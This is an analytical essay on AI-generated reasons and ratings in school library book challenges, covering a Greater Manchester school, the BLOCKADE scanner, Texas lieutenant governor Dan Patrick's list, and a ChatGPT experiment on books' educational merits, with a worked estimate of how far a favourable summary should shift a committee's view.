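A school in Greater Manchester, England, used AI to write reasons for rejecting 193 titles, including George Orwell's *1984* and Michelle Obama's *Becoming*. Particle.news' *Greater Manchester School Used AI to Justify Removing 193 Library Books* summarises the investigation by Index on Censorship, a free-expression group. The AI-written reasons became part of a case against the school's librarian, who resigned. A library committee is supposed to decide by comparing the book with the criteria. Here, AI seems to have supplied arguments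 for the label "inappropriate", and a chatbot can write such arguments for almost any verdict.

Activists have built scanners too. 404 Media reports on one called BLOCKADE, which uses a model from xAI to judge books against conservative values. Jeremy Blackburn, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, objected that the prompts for such scanners leave the definition of pornography, or of conservative values, to the model. Scanners could also burden the committees that reconsider challenged books, because software can write an objection in a minute and a careful review might take a committee 100 hours.

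These reports can't show how common the practice is. Journalists hear about districts that announce what they did or receive a records request, but not about a principal who quietly asks a chatbot about a novel. The reports also don't show that AI increased the number of removals. Mason City had to comply with the law in any case, and officials without a chatbot might have removed fewer books or removed every book on somebody else's list.

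### The Texas list

The most prominent list appeared in August 2026. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, announced a plan to lower the performance ratings of schools that break the state's law on library books. "We're coming for the books," he said (Serrano, 2026, *Dan Patrick*). Poor ratings over several years can let the state take control of a district.

Patrick said he had no list of his own but pointed schools to one from Recover America, a Christian conservative group. The Texas Tribune found that the list included *Night*, Elie Wiesel's book about the Holocaust, *Flowers for Algernon*, *Hatchet* and *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*. It also included *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which librarians said no school would stock. Patrick said this was not a ban because people could get the books elsewhere, and argued that taxpayers should not pay for children to read them.

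It is unclear how much of the list came from AI. Stroshane (2026) calls it "primarily AI-generated" and counts 2,266 titles in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, on the blog of ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom. EveryLibrary's *Statement on Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick's "War on Books"* counts 2,193 and traces them to databases of book ratings, restrictions in prisons and some AI ratings. Fox 7 Austin's *Patrick to Texas school districts* reports that Bonnie Wallace of Recover America said she had deemed more than 2,000 books inappropriate herself. The Tribune's report on the list does not mention AI.

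ALA and EveryLibrary both campaign against removals, and Wallace had reason to present the judgements as her own, so the safest conclusion is that AI supplied some of the ratings. It is hard to be more certain because the entries don't record who or what assessed each book. If each entry named the edition, the passage, the standard applied and the person or program that made the assessment, a librarian could check it in a few minutes. With only a title, she has to assess the book herself, and she can't tell whether anyone has read it.

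The list had an effect even where nobody followed it. Frank Strong, an English teacher in Austin, told the Tribune that teachers entering books in a spreadsheet ask themselves whether a title is worth their job. The same pressure led to the self-censorship described in Fiske's interviews. Some of the pressure came from the law itself, before the list. The Lubbock district ordered no library books from August 2025 to February 2026 while it worked out how to comply.

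On 21 September, EveryLibrary Action announced in *LT Gov Dan Patrick Just Lost in Texas, Let’s Win In D.C* that Patrick had backed away from the list after it caused confusion in school districts. The group was claiming victory for its own campaign, so its account deserves some caution. The State Board of Education considered some of the listed books required reading, which would have made the list hard for any district to obey.

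### Asking for merit instead of faults

Stroshane tried to show that AI ratings depend on what people ask for. He asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books from the Texas list. He published the favourable results for Erika Moen's *Let's Talk About It*, a comic-book guide to sex and relationships, and Ellen Hopkins's novel *Crank*. He calls the summaries a "one-for-one rebuttal" of the claim that such books don't belong in schools.

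The demonstration supports his point about prompts. The AI system lists merits or vulgar passages depending on which the user requests, so neither answer should impress a school board. The two requests also match Asheim's distinction between selecting and censoring.

But it does not rebut the objections, because Stroshane's prompt leads the model as well. It takes for granted that the book has educational merits. ChatGPT could probably write a respectable paragraph on the educational merits of *Fifty Shades of Grey*. A favourable summary is useful evidence only if good books get one more often than bad books do:

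odds after the summary = odds before × P(favourable, if the book belongs) / P(favourable, if it does not)

Suppose ChatGPT praises every book that a careful committee would keep and 95% of the books the committee would remove. Praise is then about 1.05 times as likely for a book the committee would keep as for one it would remove, so a member who was 50% sure that a book should stay should move to about 51% after seeing it praised. If another question drew praise for 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, the ratio would be 3, and praise would move her to 75%.

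Nobody can calculate the real ratio from Stroshane's results, since he chose books from the list and did not try any that librarians had rejected. A fairer test would include 20 books committees had kept and 20 they had turned down as inaccurate, badly written or unsuitable for the age group. Testers would give the model the full texts and the library's criteria, and ask for both merits and faults. Some of the books should be too new to have reviews, because the model might otherwise repeat a famous book's reputation, as it may have done in both examples he published.

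His legal argument is also weaker than he suggests, because it relies on *Island Trees v. Pico*, which has been little help to readers in Texas since *Little v. Llano County*. A Texas district that used a slanted prompt would be breaking ALA's norms, but a reader might have trouble winning in court.

Stroshane's practical advice is better than his experiment. He recommends against using AI to review books, much as ALA (2026) tells libraries that AI must not replace staff judgement. He points out that a chatbot may not have access to the full text or to paywalled reviews. If a district uses one anyway, he would let it clear challenged books but leave the rest to a committee of educators and librarians.

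This arrangement could save a lot of work if the chatbot were asked a good enough question. Suppose a district receives 100 challenges, and a committee would keep 80 of the books and remove 20. With the better question above, the chatbot would clear 72 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, leaving 22 for the committee. At 100 hours each, the reviews would take 2,200 hours instead of 10,000. With Stroshane's own prompt, the chatbot would clear nearly everything, and the parents who objected would rightly feel that nobody had listened. Even with the better question, six books would stay on the shelves by mistake, so anyone whose challenge the chatbot dismissed should still be able to ask for a committee review.
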